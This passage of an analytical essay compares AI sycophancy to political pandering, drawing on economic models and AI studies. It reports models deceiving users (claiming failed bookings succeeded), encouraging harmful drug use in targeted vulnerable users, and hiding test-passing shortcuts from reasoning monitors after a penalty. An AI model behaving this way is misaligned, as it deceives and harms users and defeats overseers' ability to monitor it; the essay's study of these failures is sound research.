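The most alarming results come from experiments with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other AI models that played its users. The Llama model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the scenarios.

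In one scenario, the AI tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the AI learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked to the AI as if it were a therapist and said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. They rewarded encouragement, and within a few rounds of training the AI learned to encourage them.

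Realistically, not all users would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did. Even when only 2% of users did, the AI learned to recognize them from their background information and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Among 1,000 users, 20 would reward the harmful answer and 980 would punish it. An AI that had to treat everyone alike would lose far more approval than it gained by giving that answer, so the majority's disapproval would protect the minority. An AI that can tell users apart can give the answer only to the 20, gaining their approval without losing any from the 980. Personalization removes a protection that people have when a government must choose one policy for everyone. Using paid raters is also safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer.

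The harm is also easy to miss. When 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 users would include none of them 36% of the time. The model that targeted this 2% scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking scenario it made the problem subtler. The trained model stopped lying about the booking and began to talk users out of making one, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

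These experiments show that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often real users would reward it. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated vulnerable users to be gullible or overdependent, and they acknowledge that the simulated ratings are plausible only for certain minorities of users in some scenarios. The training method is realistic, however, since OpenAI used real users' ratings for its 2025 GPT‑4o update.

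### When people choose against their own interests

In most of these cases, people approve of something because they don't know its consequences. But people also choose things they know aren't good for them. Someone may keep chatting with an AI that always agrees with them even though they would rather have honest advice.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models this as a split between two parts of a person's mind. The deliberate part decides whether to start a conversation, and the impulsive part decides how long it lasts. The AI tries to maximize the time people spend with it.

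Suppose a therapy chatbot can either validate users or challenge them. Validation keeps a user talking for 30 minutes and is worth 8 points to them, while a challenge takes 10 minutes and is worth 10. Most other users are happy with validation, so the chatbot starts by validating. A user who wants to be challenged can refuse to continue. They give up 8 points now, but the chatbot learns to challenge them from the next session on.

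If the user gives each session g times as much weight as the one before, accepting validation forever is worth 8/(1 − g), and refusing once is worth 10g/(1 − g). Refusing is better only if g is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as how far ahead the user must look, which is 1/(1 − g), or five sessions in this case. In general, with a for the value of the tempting option and b for the value of the better one, the user must look further ahead than

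b / (b − a).

The user would have to look 20 sessions ahead if validation were worth 9.5 points, but just over one session ahead if it were worth 2. Serious harms are therefore easier to escape than mild ones, as they were for the voters choosing between actions X and Y.

An "I don't want this" button can make this easier, even if the effort of pressing it takes half a point from the user. The user can then tell the chatbot what they want without refusing validation every time, and needs to look only about four sessions ahead instead of five. The button works because it separates what people want from what holds their attention.

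The theory assumes that people have a settled view of what is good for them, but they may not. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often make up their preferences on the spot. When the team excluded the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

Shirali also assumes that users can tell which option is better for them. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering AI as "objective," "fair" or "honest." Someone who thinks they are already getting honest advice has no reason to press the button.

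## Does giving approvers more or later information fix the problem?

People who mistake flattery for honest advice might rate an AI differently if they knew more. Suppose an AI has encouraged someone to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. The developer could wait to ask for a rating until the restaurant has succeeded or failed. It could also let the person read the AI's reasoning, or give them an independent accountant's report on the advice.

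In the models of pandering described earlier, officials stop pandering once voters learn outcomes often enough. Showing approvers an agent's conduct is a less reliable fix and can make the agent behave worse.

### Seeing results and seeing choices

The economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1979 that, in a standard model of employment, an employer never loses by learning more about an employee. But that employer can tie pay by contract to whatever they observe. Voters can only keep or replace an official, so officials care about how their actions make them look. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that extra information can do harm when officials care about this.

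In a version of Prat's example, 80 fund managers each decide whether to buy an obscure company's shares or bet against them. Half of the shares will rise. Forty managers are able, which means they always recognize a share that will rise but can only guess about one that will fall. The other 40 always guess. No manager knows which kind they are.

If all 80 managers act on their own information, 50 make money and 30 lose it. Of the 50 who make money, 30 are able (60%), compared with ten of the 30 who lose money (33%). Investors who see only the profit or loss will therefore think better of managers who make money. Managers look most able when they are right, so they do act on their information.

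Now suppose investors can also see what each manager did.

| Manager's choice | Result | Able | Guessing | Share who are able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought | Gain | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Bought | Loss | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Bet against | Gain | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Bet against | Loss | 0 | 10 | 0% |

A manager who bought the share looks much better than one who bet against it if the share rises, and equally good if it falls. Buying is therefore safer for a manager's reputation, so all 80 buy, including the 30 whose information favored betting against it. Only 40 of them make money. Investors also learn nothing about which managers are able, because all 80 made the same choice.

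Letting investors see managers' choices isn't always harmful. If able managers could also recognize a falling share at least 75% of the time, betting against a share would no longer look so bad. Managers would keep following their information, and investors would learn more by seeing their choices.

But investors have to commit in advance not to look at managers' choices. Once managers have acted on their own information, looking always helps investors pick the able ones, so without a commitment, managers will expect them to look. Prat finds that this commitment matters most when looking would be most informative.

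Prat concludes that people should see an action only when they can also see its consequences. Freedom of information laws often work this way. In Sweden, citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government has carried it out. The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1974 to let presidents keep some discussions private. It wrote that people who expect publicity may "temper candor with a concern for appearances."

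The financial evidence is suggestive but weak. Prat cites a 1992 study in which American pension funds earned less than mutual funds, although professionals monitor pension funds more closely and discuss strategy with their managers. Pension fund managers may have chosen investments that were easy to defend in a meeting. But the two kinds of fund also differ in many other ways.

Someone who rates an AI usually sees the answer but not its consequences. Prat recommends the opposite. A developer can't hide the answer from the person who asked for it, but can delay the rating until that person has seen more of the consequences.

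### Rating advice after its consequences

Waiting for real consequences before asking people's opinions would be slow and would mean letting people come to harm. In *RLHS*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed simulating the consequences instead. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, gives evaluators information about the simulated consequences when they compare two answers.

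1. A customer with a particular need, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see their features and the customer can't.
2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television isn't 8K.
4. An evaluator who knows the outcome compares two such conversations and picks the better one.
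5. Developers use these picks for ordinary preference training.

In ordinary RLHF, evaluators have to predict the outcome, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. For example, it can make a purchase look like a success by saying that the television is 8K. In the new method, the simulator works out the outcome independently of what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

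Another language model simulated the customers and evaluators during training. The researchers then tested the trained models with 200 people, who shopped with a chatbot and rated it before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
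| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Buying nothing counts as 0, so people who used the first chatbot would on average have been better off buying nothing. But customers' first ratings, given at the end of the conversation, were almost the same for both chatbots. A company relying on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served customers better.

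These effects are large, although each participant got prewritten replies in one of only ten scenarios. The benefit also spread only partly to other subjects. On a general test of AI trustworthiness, the model's score for avoiding false statements rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after this training. Its sycophancy score, where lower is better, improved only from 0.685 to 0.667.

The main weakness is that the simulator may be wrong. It can look up a television's resolution in the specifications, but it has to predict what will happen to a new restaurant or a marriage. The researchers point out that misleading the user doesn't help the chatbot exploit the simulator's mistakes, since what it tells the user doesn't change the simulated result. But the chatbot can still learn to give bad advice that the simulator wrongly predicts will work.

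How accurate does the simulator need to be? In the earlier example of two actions, X gives people 3 points now and costs them 5 later, while Y gives them 1 now and 1 later. Suppose evaluators believe the simulator, which gets Y right but predicts a later harm of h for X. They will prefer Y if

3 − h < 2,

or whenever h is above 1. The simulator can therefore miss almost four-fifths of the harm and still lead evaluators to the better action. But if it misses the harm completely, X will look better by 3 points to 2, and evaluators will think they have already taken the consequences into account. A simulator that learned from people's approval could easily share their optimism about restaurants.

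Simulation is most useful when the consequences are predictable but people don't think about them, and much less useful when nobody knows what will happen. In those cases, developers would have to follow up with real users months later, and many of them would have forgotten the advice or stopped using the product.

### When watching more closely removes the reason to compromise

In Prat's example, letting approvers see choices does harm because the wrong choice can look better than the right one. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2014) shows that information can make voters worse off even when a worse policy never improves an official's chances of reelection.

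Suppose voters want a policy at 0 on a line, and their loss is the square of the policy's distance from 0. Half of all officials are moderates, who always choose 0. The other half are extremists. An extremist in office wants a policy at 1, and an extremist challenger wants one at −1. Extremists care only about policy, so they want reelection mainly to keep the other side out.

If voters can see the policy, they will replace any politician who chooses something other than 0, because only an extremist would do that. An extremist who chooses 0.5 loses the election just as surely as one who chooses 1, so extremists will either choose 0, as a moderate would, or choose exactly the policy they want.

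If voters can't see the policy, they judge by how well off they feel, which depends on both the policy and luck. Each small step toward 0 then slightly improves the extremist's chance of reelection, so the extremist compromises.

Whether this is better for voters depends on how much the second term matters compared with the first. The following results come from Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita's equations, assuming luck typically matters about as much as one point of loss.

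| Weight on the second term | What voters see | Extremist's first policy | Voters' average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | The policy | 1 | 0.44 |
| 25% | Only how well off they feel | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 30% | The policy | 0 | 0.15 |
| 30% | Only how well off they feel | 0.71 | 0.31 |

At 25%, extremists don't care enough about the next term to imitate a moderate, so informed voters get the extreme policy and do worse than uninformed ones. At 30%, extremists do imitate moderates, and informed voters do much better. Extremists start imitating moderates at 2/7, or about 29%. Even then, information has a drawback, because voters can't tell a real moderate from an imitator and may re-elect an extremist who then follows his own preferences in the second term.

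Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita argue that a survey of what voters know can't show how well a democracy works, since officials change their behavior when voters learn more, not that voters should know less. The same caution applies to tests of AI. If a test fails an answer for any exaggeration, a model gains nothing by exaggerating less, and training may not produce complete honesty. Partial credit would at least reward each improvement.

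### Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

Developers can watch an AI's behavior more closely than voters can watch an official's, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning sometimes shows that a model plans to take a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the bug. An obvious response is to penalize the model whenever it writes such a plan.

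Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. They cite it as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

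| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought it was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more. If it took 100 shortcuts at the start and that number then rose by 26%, the number of silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46.

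This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere. But in a similar Google run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty is the most likely reason for the silence.

The result fits Prat's argument that people judged on visible conduct will choose conduct that looks good. But the developer can still read the reasoning to find out what a model is doing and keep that information out of the score the model trains on.

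A developer who reads in a model's reasoning that it is cheating will rightly want to do something about it. But if the company trains ten versions and releases the one whose reasoning looks most honest, it has selected for reasoning that looks honest, though with far less pressure than thousands of rounds of training would apply. It is safer to use the reasoning to find the faulty test, repair it, and train again.

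### Do independent reports change votes?

Someone else can watch officials on voters' behalf. In 2003 the Brazilian government began auditing how municipalities chosen by lottery had spent federal money. It published the results and sent them to the media.

In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), the economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared mayors whose audits came out before the 2004 election with mayors whose equally bad audits came out after it. For mayors with two reported violations, publication before the election reduced the chance of reelection by about 7 percentage points, and by about 11 points where there was a local radio station to spread the news. Because a lottery decided which mayors the government audited first, this is good evidence that the reports themselves made voters less likely to reelect corrupt mayors.

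Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan later studied whether audits also change what mayors do, in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018). Municipalities that had been audited before had 8% less corruption when auditors returned, and were 20% more likely to face later legal action. Although the audits affected votes, the researchers estimate that most of the fall in corruption came from officials' fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution.

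Other attempts to inform voters have been less successful. In *Voter Information Campaigns and Political Accountability* (2019), Thad Dunning and colleagues coordinated the design of seven randomized trials in six countries that gave voters nonpartisan information about how politicians had performed. They decided how to combine the results before seeing any data. Overall, they found no evidence that the information changed how people voted. This is strong evidence about typical information campaigns, because the teams had committed to publishing the combined result whatever it was.

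Brazil itself doesn't explain the difference, since one of the trials took place there. The researchers in that trial told voters whether the state's auditors had approved or rejected their mayor's accounts, and this didn't noticeably affect the vote.

How the information spread is a more likely explanation. A radio report reaches many people at once, so neighbors can discuss it and rival candidates can use it. A leaflet from a stranger reaches one household, which may not trust it or remember it. The Brazilian audits had a stronger effect in places with local radio, which supports this explanation, but those places may differ in other ways. The content also differed, since evidence of corruption is more shocking than a performance score.

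The trials also don't answer Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita's question. When voters get information shortly before an election, officials have already made most of their decisions. Such a trial can show whether voters respond to the information, but not whether officials would behave differently if they had expected it from the start. The later Brazilian study is more useful here because it measured what mayors did after an audit.

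This makes a warning label an unpromising remedy for AI. If people ignore a leaflet about their mayor, many will also ignore a notice that a chatbot tends to flatter them, especially while it is flattering them. A published test that reporters and competitors can use against the developer is more like the Brazilian audits, and a test that can also lead to a penalty resembles them even more.

### Auditors who need approval

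Outside testing of AI is already common. Google's safety report has sections on independent testing for chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a comparison in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Few users could learn this from their own conversations.

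But an auditor is an agent too. Suppose a manager at an AI company hires an auditor whose tests are right about a model 80% of the time, while the manager's own hunch is right 60% of the time. If the manager thinks well of auditors who confirm the hunch, and the auditor can guess what it is, the auditor does best by reporting the hunch instead of the test results. The company then pays for a report that is right 60% of the time and only repeats what the manager already believed.

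Prat describes a model by the economist Canice Prendergast in which this happens. An employee investigates something for an employer and has some idea of what the employer thinks, so the employee slants the report toward that view. The employer can prevent this by paying the same amount whatever the report says. The employee then reports honestly, but has no reason to investigate thoroughly. An auditor on a fixed fee could have the same problem.

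Auditors who depend on the public instead of the developer can err in the other direction. Suppose 50 of 100 auditors secretly side with developers and pass every model. The other 50 are honest and pass only the half of models that deserve it.

| Verdict | Honest auditors | Auditors on developers' side | Share who are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 25 | 50 | 33% |
| Fail | 25 | 0 | 100% |

An honest auditor who wants the public's trust now has a reason to fail a safe model, because passing it looks suspicious. Maskin and Tirole describe two similar results. Christopher Avery and Margaret Meyer model an evaluator who may be biased toward a candidate and is tough on the candidate to protect their own reputation. Stephen Morris models an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants but still withholds the truth if saying it would make the adviser seem prejudiced.

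Publishing each auditor's past verdicts may not solve this, because Avery and Meyer found that it can make evaluators less honest without revealing which ones are biased. A record of verdicts shows only what auditors chose, just as a list of the shares a fund manager bought doesn't show how they performed. Recording whether the models they passed later caused harm would be better, but when disasters are rare, an auditor could have a perfect record for years by luck.

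Another approach is to rely less on the auditor's word. Devdariani models an adviser who has private information and wants a particular decision, and shows that the decision-maker can benefit by requiring public investigation. In the best arrangement, an adviser with favorable news has to carry out the most thorough investigation possible, while one with unfavorable news has to do much less and so has a reason to admit it. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that calls its model safe would have to pay for the fullest public tests, and outsiders could examine the results themselves.

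## When should decisions be taken out of approvers' hands or bound by rules?

Giving approvers better information still leaves the decision to them. Governments take some decisions out of voters' hands and limit others by law. Central bankers set interest rates without asking voters, and a legal limit on debt binds whoever wins the next election. AI developers do something similar when they train a model on written principles as well as ratings, or let experts block a version that users like.

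The basic case for taking decisions out of approvers' hands comes from Maskin and Tirole's model. In it, an official whom voters can't remove, such as a judge, serves them better than one who always panders, provided that officials are more likely to share the public's interests than the popular choice is to be right. But unlike the judge in the model, most appointed officials answer to someone, which affects what they do.

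### Pleasing voters or impressing peers

Alesina and Tabellini (2007), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, compare elected politicians with senior appointed officials such as central bankers. Politicians want another term. Appointed officials want to look able, because a good reputation leads to better jobs or is a source of pride. In both cases

result = ability + effort + luck,

and observers see only the result.

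An elected official only needs to beat the result voters expect from a challenger and gains nothing from a larger margin, whereas an appointed official's reputation rises with every improvement. Suppose luck and ability affect the result with standard deviations of 1 and s, another term and a reputation for talent are each worth 1, and effort e reduces the official's payoff by e²/2. Then an appointed official's effort is s²/(s² + 1) and an elected official's is about 0.4/√(s² + 1).

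| How widely ability varies (s) | Effort of an appointed official | Effort of an elected official |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

When people differ widely in ability, a good result is strong evidence of talent, so appointed officials work hard to produce one. Elected officials have less reason to, because the election depends so much on talent that a little extra effort rarely changes who wins. When almost anyone could do the job, elected officials work harder than appointed ones.

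Appointed officials therefore suit tasks where ability matters more than effort, or where nobody can be sure an official has the ability. Elected officials suit tasks where effort matters more and most candidates are able enough. Both kinds of official make less effort when results depend more on luck, so the difficulty of judging results isn't in itself a reason to prefer either. It becomes a reason to prefer appointed officials if their peers can judge technical work that voters can't. In Britain, for example, politicians choose the inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it.

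AI training has no obvious counterpart to effort, but it does raise the question of who can judge the work. If doctors rate a model's medical answers, the model is in a similar position to the central banker. It is still trained to win approval, and it will learn any mistake that doctors share, but doctors are harder to fool about medicine than most users.

Deciding who gets what is different, because an official can perform below average and still win a majority. Suppose three voters expect an average official to produce 6 points of benefits. They don't know whom a challenger would favor, so each expects 2 points from one. Two of them will therefore vote for an incumbent who gives them at least 2 points each, even if the third gets nothing. The incumbent can stay in office by producing only 4 points, a third less than average.

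An appointed official who has to divide benefits equally can't win support this way. Alesina and Tabellini cite research by Stuti Khemani on India, where a nonpolitical commission and a commission of politicians both distribute money to the states. The nonpolitical one followed the stated fairness goals more closely. This compares only two bodies in one country, but it is a real case of officials doing a similar task under different incentives.

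If nobody can hold the appointed official to an equal split, cautious voters may prefer the politician, who at least has to please two people out of three. Politicians always prefer to keep these decisions, because handing out benefits helps them win. A company that profits from the time people spend with its AI has a similar reason not to let outside experts decide how engaging the AI should be.

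### When elections serve people better

In an earlier version of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2004) add that politicians are better placed to decide when flexibility is valuable, when small, powerful interest groups have little at stake, when a decision affects many other policies, or when the government needs to compensate the losers. Politicians are a poor choice when they will be tempted to abandon today's best plan later, which is the usual problem with a budget before an election.

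An appointed official can also serve people badly because of who makes the appointment. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate compared elected and appointed utility regulators. As Alesina and Tabellini summarize the argument, electing a regulator directly lets voters separate utility regulation from other issues. Suppose 90 of 100 voters want lower electricity bills, but nearly all of them choose a governor based on schools and taxes. A governor who appoints a regulator friendly to the power company loses few votes and may gain the company's support. If voters elect the regulator separately, electricity is the only issue in that election, and the 90 get their way.

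People who choose an AI also have to take its traits as a bundle. Someone who dislikes flattery may stay with a flattering model because it writes good code, and their continued use then counts as approval of both. Asking users about flattery separately would serve them better than taking the decision away from them.

### An informed body in between

Voters can also leave the choice of an official to people who know more than they do. In 2004, about 60% of American cities with more than 25,000 residents had a chief executive who was appointed, typically by the city council, rather than elected. *Executive Performance under Direct and Hierarchical Accountability Structures* (Vlaicu, 2009) models this arrangement. In the model, voters elect the council, which learns things sooner than they do but knows less than the executive.

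Direct election gives voters more control over the executive, while appointment gives the executive more room to do something unpopular but right, because the council may know that it is right. Vlaicu compares how executives behave under the two arrangements, not how well off voters end up. On issues where voters have little idea which policy is best, executives in Vlaicu's model always behave better under appointment. Where voters have strong and usually correct views, appointment leads to better behavior only if executives badly want to keep their jobs. Otherwise, direct election works better, since there is less pandering to prevent.

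Voters must at least believe that the council is independent of the executive. If they think the two have the same aims, they will blame the council for the executive's unpopular decisions, and the executive will pander to protect the council.

AI developers are in the council's position. They know more about a model than its users do, and they can reward it for answers that users wouldn't have rewarded. But users blame the developer for a model they dislike and may cancel their subscriptions. A developer that can't afford to lose those subscriptions will train the model to please users, even if it carefully keeps their thumbs-up ratings out of training.

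### Longer terms and last terms

A milder way to insulate officials is to hold elections less often. Suppose an official makes one decision at the start of each year, and its costs appear 18 months later. With a two-year term, voters see the costs of the first decision before they vote but not those of the second. With a four-year term, they see the costs of the first three decisions but not those of the fourth.

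Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin (2025), in *Fiscal policy and politicians' term length*, compared the 1937 to 2008 budgets of American states, which moved from two-year to four-year terms for governors at different times. Longer terms reduced both spending and revenue by about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of GDP. Governors spent less on current items and brought in less money from the federal government.

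This happened mainly in states where the governor expected a close race, so the extra spending under short terms was probably meant to win votes. Voters weren't necessarily better off without it, because some of the spending may have been useful, and a state that gets less federal money isn't obviously better governed. With longer terms, voters who elect a bad governor may also have to wait four years instead of two to replace them.

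Term limits go further, because an official who can't run again has no electoral reason to pander or to behave well. In the earlier example from Maskin and Tirole's model, officials in their last term are right 80% of the time. Officials who can run again may all pander when feedback is rare, and are then right 70% of the time. If voters find out the results more than half the time, these officials are always right. A term limit therefore helps when voters get little feedback and does harm when they get plenty.

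Klein and Sakurai found that Brazilian mayors follow significantly different budget policies in their first and second terms, according to *National elections and sub-national electoral cycles* (López-Villavicencio and Oriola, 2025). This fits the idea that the prospect of reelection matters. But second-term mayors also have more experience and have already won twice, so we can't tell from this difference alone whether the prospect of reelection makes mayors better or worse.

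### Rules that move the problem

A government can also leave elected officials in charge but restrict what they may do. Germany's constitution, for example, limits the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for the economic cycle) to 0.35% of GDP. In the 25 European Union countries that López-Villavicencio and Oriola studied, the average number of budget rules per country rose from 2.4 in 2000 to 6.7 in 2020.

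López-Villavicencio and Oriola examined 237 regions of these countries from 1995 to 2022. Around national elections, public spending in the regions rose and taxes on income and wealth fell. Strong budget rules, with good monitoring and automatic corrections, tended to restrain the spending, though in some cases they had little effect. Governments with strong rules relied more on tax cuts instead. This shift was more pronounced when the incumbent was running again, as we would expect if the aim was to win votes.

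The measurements are rough. Regional spending figures weren't available, so the researchers used the output of sectors such as public administration, education and health. Their tax measure is the growth in taxes collected per person, which can fall without any change in the law. Careful governments may also be the ones that adopt strict rules. The researchers tried to account for this by using the spread of such rules from country to country, which is reasonable but assumes that the spread has no other link to budgets.

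A rule can be worth having even if it moves part of the problem elsewhere. Suppose it prevents 3 points of wasteful spending but leads to 1 extra point of harmful tax cuts. People are better off as long as a point of tax cuts does less than three times as much harm as a point of spending. The danger is greatest when officials turn to something less visible, because then nobody can tell whether the rule has helped.

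Broader rules don't fully solve this. A limit on the deficit covers spending and taxes together, but governments can keep spending off the books, reclassify it or postpone payments. Rules also need exceptions. The European Union suspended its budget rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, when average government spending rose from 47% of GDP to 53% in a year. Few people would want a rule that prevented that increase, but if governments can suspend a rule in an emergency, they have a reason to declare emergencies.

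AI training has already produced the same shift. When Google mistakenly penalized a model for writing about shortcuts, the model wrote about them less and more often took them without saying so. When Williams and colleagues filtered out conversations in which a model lied about a booking, it began to talk people out of booking. A rule against telling users they are right when they are wrong could still leave a model free to flatter them through its tone or by leaving out bad news.

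### Written rules for AI

OpenAI publishes its rules for its models as the Model Spec. On October 29, 2026, it reorganized them around five values, which it set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Its models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, leave people in charge of their own choices, and show care.

The new version deals with approval directly. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". It wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or to consequences they had overlooked, which is close to asking what would be good for the user. But OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides what someone really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can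 point out that they may regret it, but should let them decide whether to send it.

OpenAI distinguishes between hard rules, which users can't override, and defaults, which they can. Truthfulness is a default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can change it only by explicit instruction, so that the model's view of the facts doesn't drift to suit them. This gives users' explicit requests more weight than the responses they reward.

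Any OpenAI employee can propose a rule change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Users can comment but have no vote. According to Mowshowitz, in October OpenAI moved the rule about controlling an action's side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. Publishing the rules lets people outside the company see such a change, but it doesn't give them the power to stop it.

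OpenAI also does much of the checking. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested its models on 596 prompts covering the text-only parts of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied on 72% of them and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 84% and 87%. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own. The prompts were everyday requests, not attempts to trick the model, and a trivial violation counted as much as a dangerous one. Part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules OpenAI wrote after training them.

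*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models, found similar scores for the best models it tested from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's rules and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's, though GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Both companies have since rewritten their rules, so none of these scores measures compliance with the current versions.

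The scores also can't show how much difference the written rules made, because a more capable model may follow any instructions better. To measure the rules' effect, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without them and compare the results.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude, which it replaced with a much longer version in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude uses the principles in training to criticize and revise its own answers, so that human feedback isn't the only guide. *Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and Anthropic promises to be open about departures from it, for example in its reports on new models. Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic doesn't specify who is in charge of changes or who has to approve them. He also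 thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend, since it is at best a second draft.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, but Anthropic still finds it in Claude's conversations. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to company figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). There is no comparable figure for a Claude trained without the constitution, so these figures don't show how much sycophancy the rules removed. The rates are highest on subjects without agreed right answers, where the classifier's verdicts are also hardest to check.

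In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Alan Chan argues that developers should report regularly on how well their models follow the rules they publish for them. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to submitting such rules to regulators. But they probably have to document compliance only for behavior linked to large-scale risks, such as harmful manipulation, so ordinary flattery may not be covered.

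Chan also says reporting could backfire, because developers who have to show high compliance may write vaguer rules or leave out the ones that are hard to follow. Training a model on good rules isn't enough if someone can change its instructions afterward. In July 2025 an unauthorized change to the standing instructions for xAI's Grok led it to make frequent antisemitic comments.

### Who can overrule the users?

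Experts can protect users before a model is released. After OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT‑4o, it promised to block future releases if testers had doubts, even when A/B tests looked good.

The value of a veto depends on how well the experts identify harmful versions. Suppose that ten of every 100 new versions would harm users who like them, and that expert testers object to seven of those ten and to nine of the other 90. Blocking all 16 prevents seven harmful releases and delays nine good ones. This is worthwhile if a harmful release does at least 1.3 times as much damage as delaying a good one. If the harm is serious enough, a veto can be worthwhile even when testers raise many false alarms.

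But OpenAI chooses the testers, decides how seriously to take their objections and can change the policy. Such a veto can stop a company from making a mistake it wants to avoid, though it does little if the company cares more about winning approval.

Anthropic has tried to insulate itself from shareholder pressure. Under the structure in its October 2026 filing to go public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the board, and the trustees can't directly own company stock. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else through a single share. Other shareholders would therefore have little power to make the company put growth ahead of users' interests.

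The Trust's power has no end date, but the company's rules allow for amending it. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the company's annual assessment of its own progress toward its charter, with closing commentary from the Trust, which is part of Anthropic's governance. Nobody can yet say whether the Trust has made Claude less sycophantic, because there is no similar company without a trust to compare. The Trust also protects Anthropic from only one source of pressure. The company still needs customers, who can leave if they don't like what Claude tells them.

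### When disapproval changes nothing

Taking a decision out of approvers' hands prevents their mistakes, but it also stops them from removing a bad agent. Suppose an official makes ten decisions, and the popular choice is right in seven of them. An official who panders gets seven right. An official who can't be removed has an 80% chance of sharing the public's aims and getting all ten right, and a 20% chance of having opposite aims and getting all ten wrong. The second official gets eight right on average, but the public can't remove them if their aims turn out to be opposite.

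The average rises if someone other than the voters can remove the official. Suppose that after each decision, independent reviewers have a 50% chance of recognizing a bad official and appointing a replacement, who again has an 80% chance of sharing the public's aims. If the reviewers never remove a good official by mistake, the average is about 9.5. Independent review can therefore correct bad appointments while preserving most of the benefit of insulating officials from public opinion.

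OpenAI and Anthropic both try to keep their models open to this kind of correction. OpenAI's new Model Spec has a section on supporting people's attempts to oversee, correct or shut down the model, and Anthropic makes not undermining human oversight Claude's first priority. A model that follows these rules can tell a user something unwelcome and still accept retraining if it turns out to be wrong.

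But the people who correct the model mostly work for the developer. If the developer's aims are bad, a model that accepts correction will accept bad corrections. Written rules don't help, because the developer can rewrite them. A trust doesn't help either if its trustees share the developer's aims.

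## How far does the comparison with elections hold, and when is approval-seeking the safer choice?

The election models describe officials who want to keep their jobs. An AI system differs from them in ways that sometimes make approval-seeking less harmful than in politics and sometimes make it more harmful.

### How an AI differs from a politician

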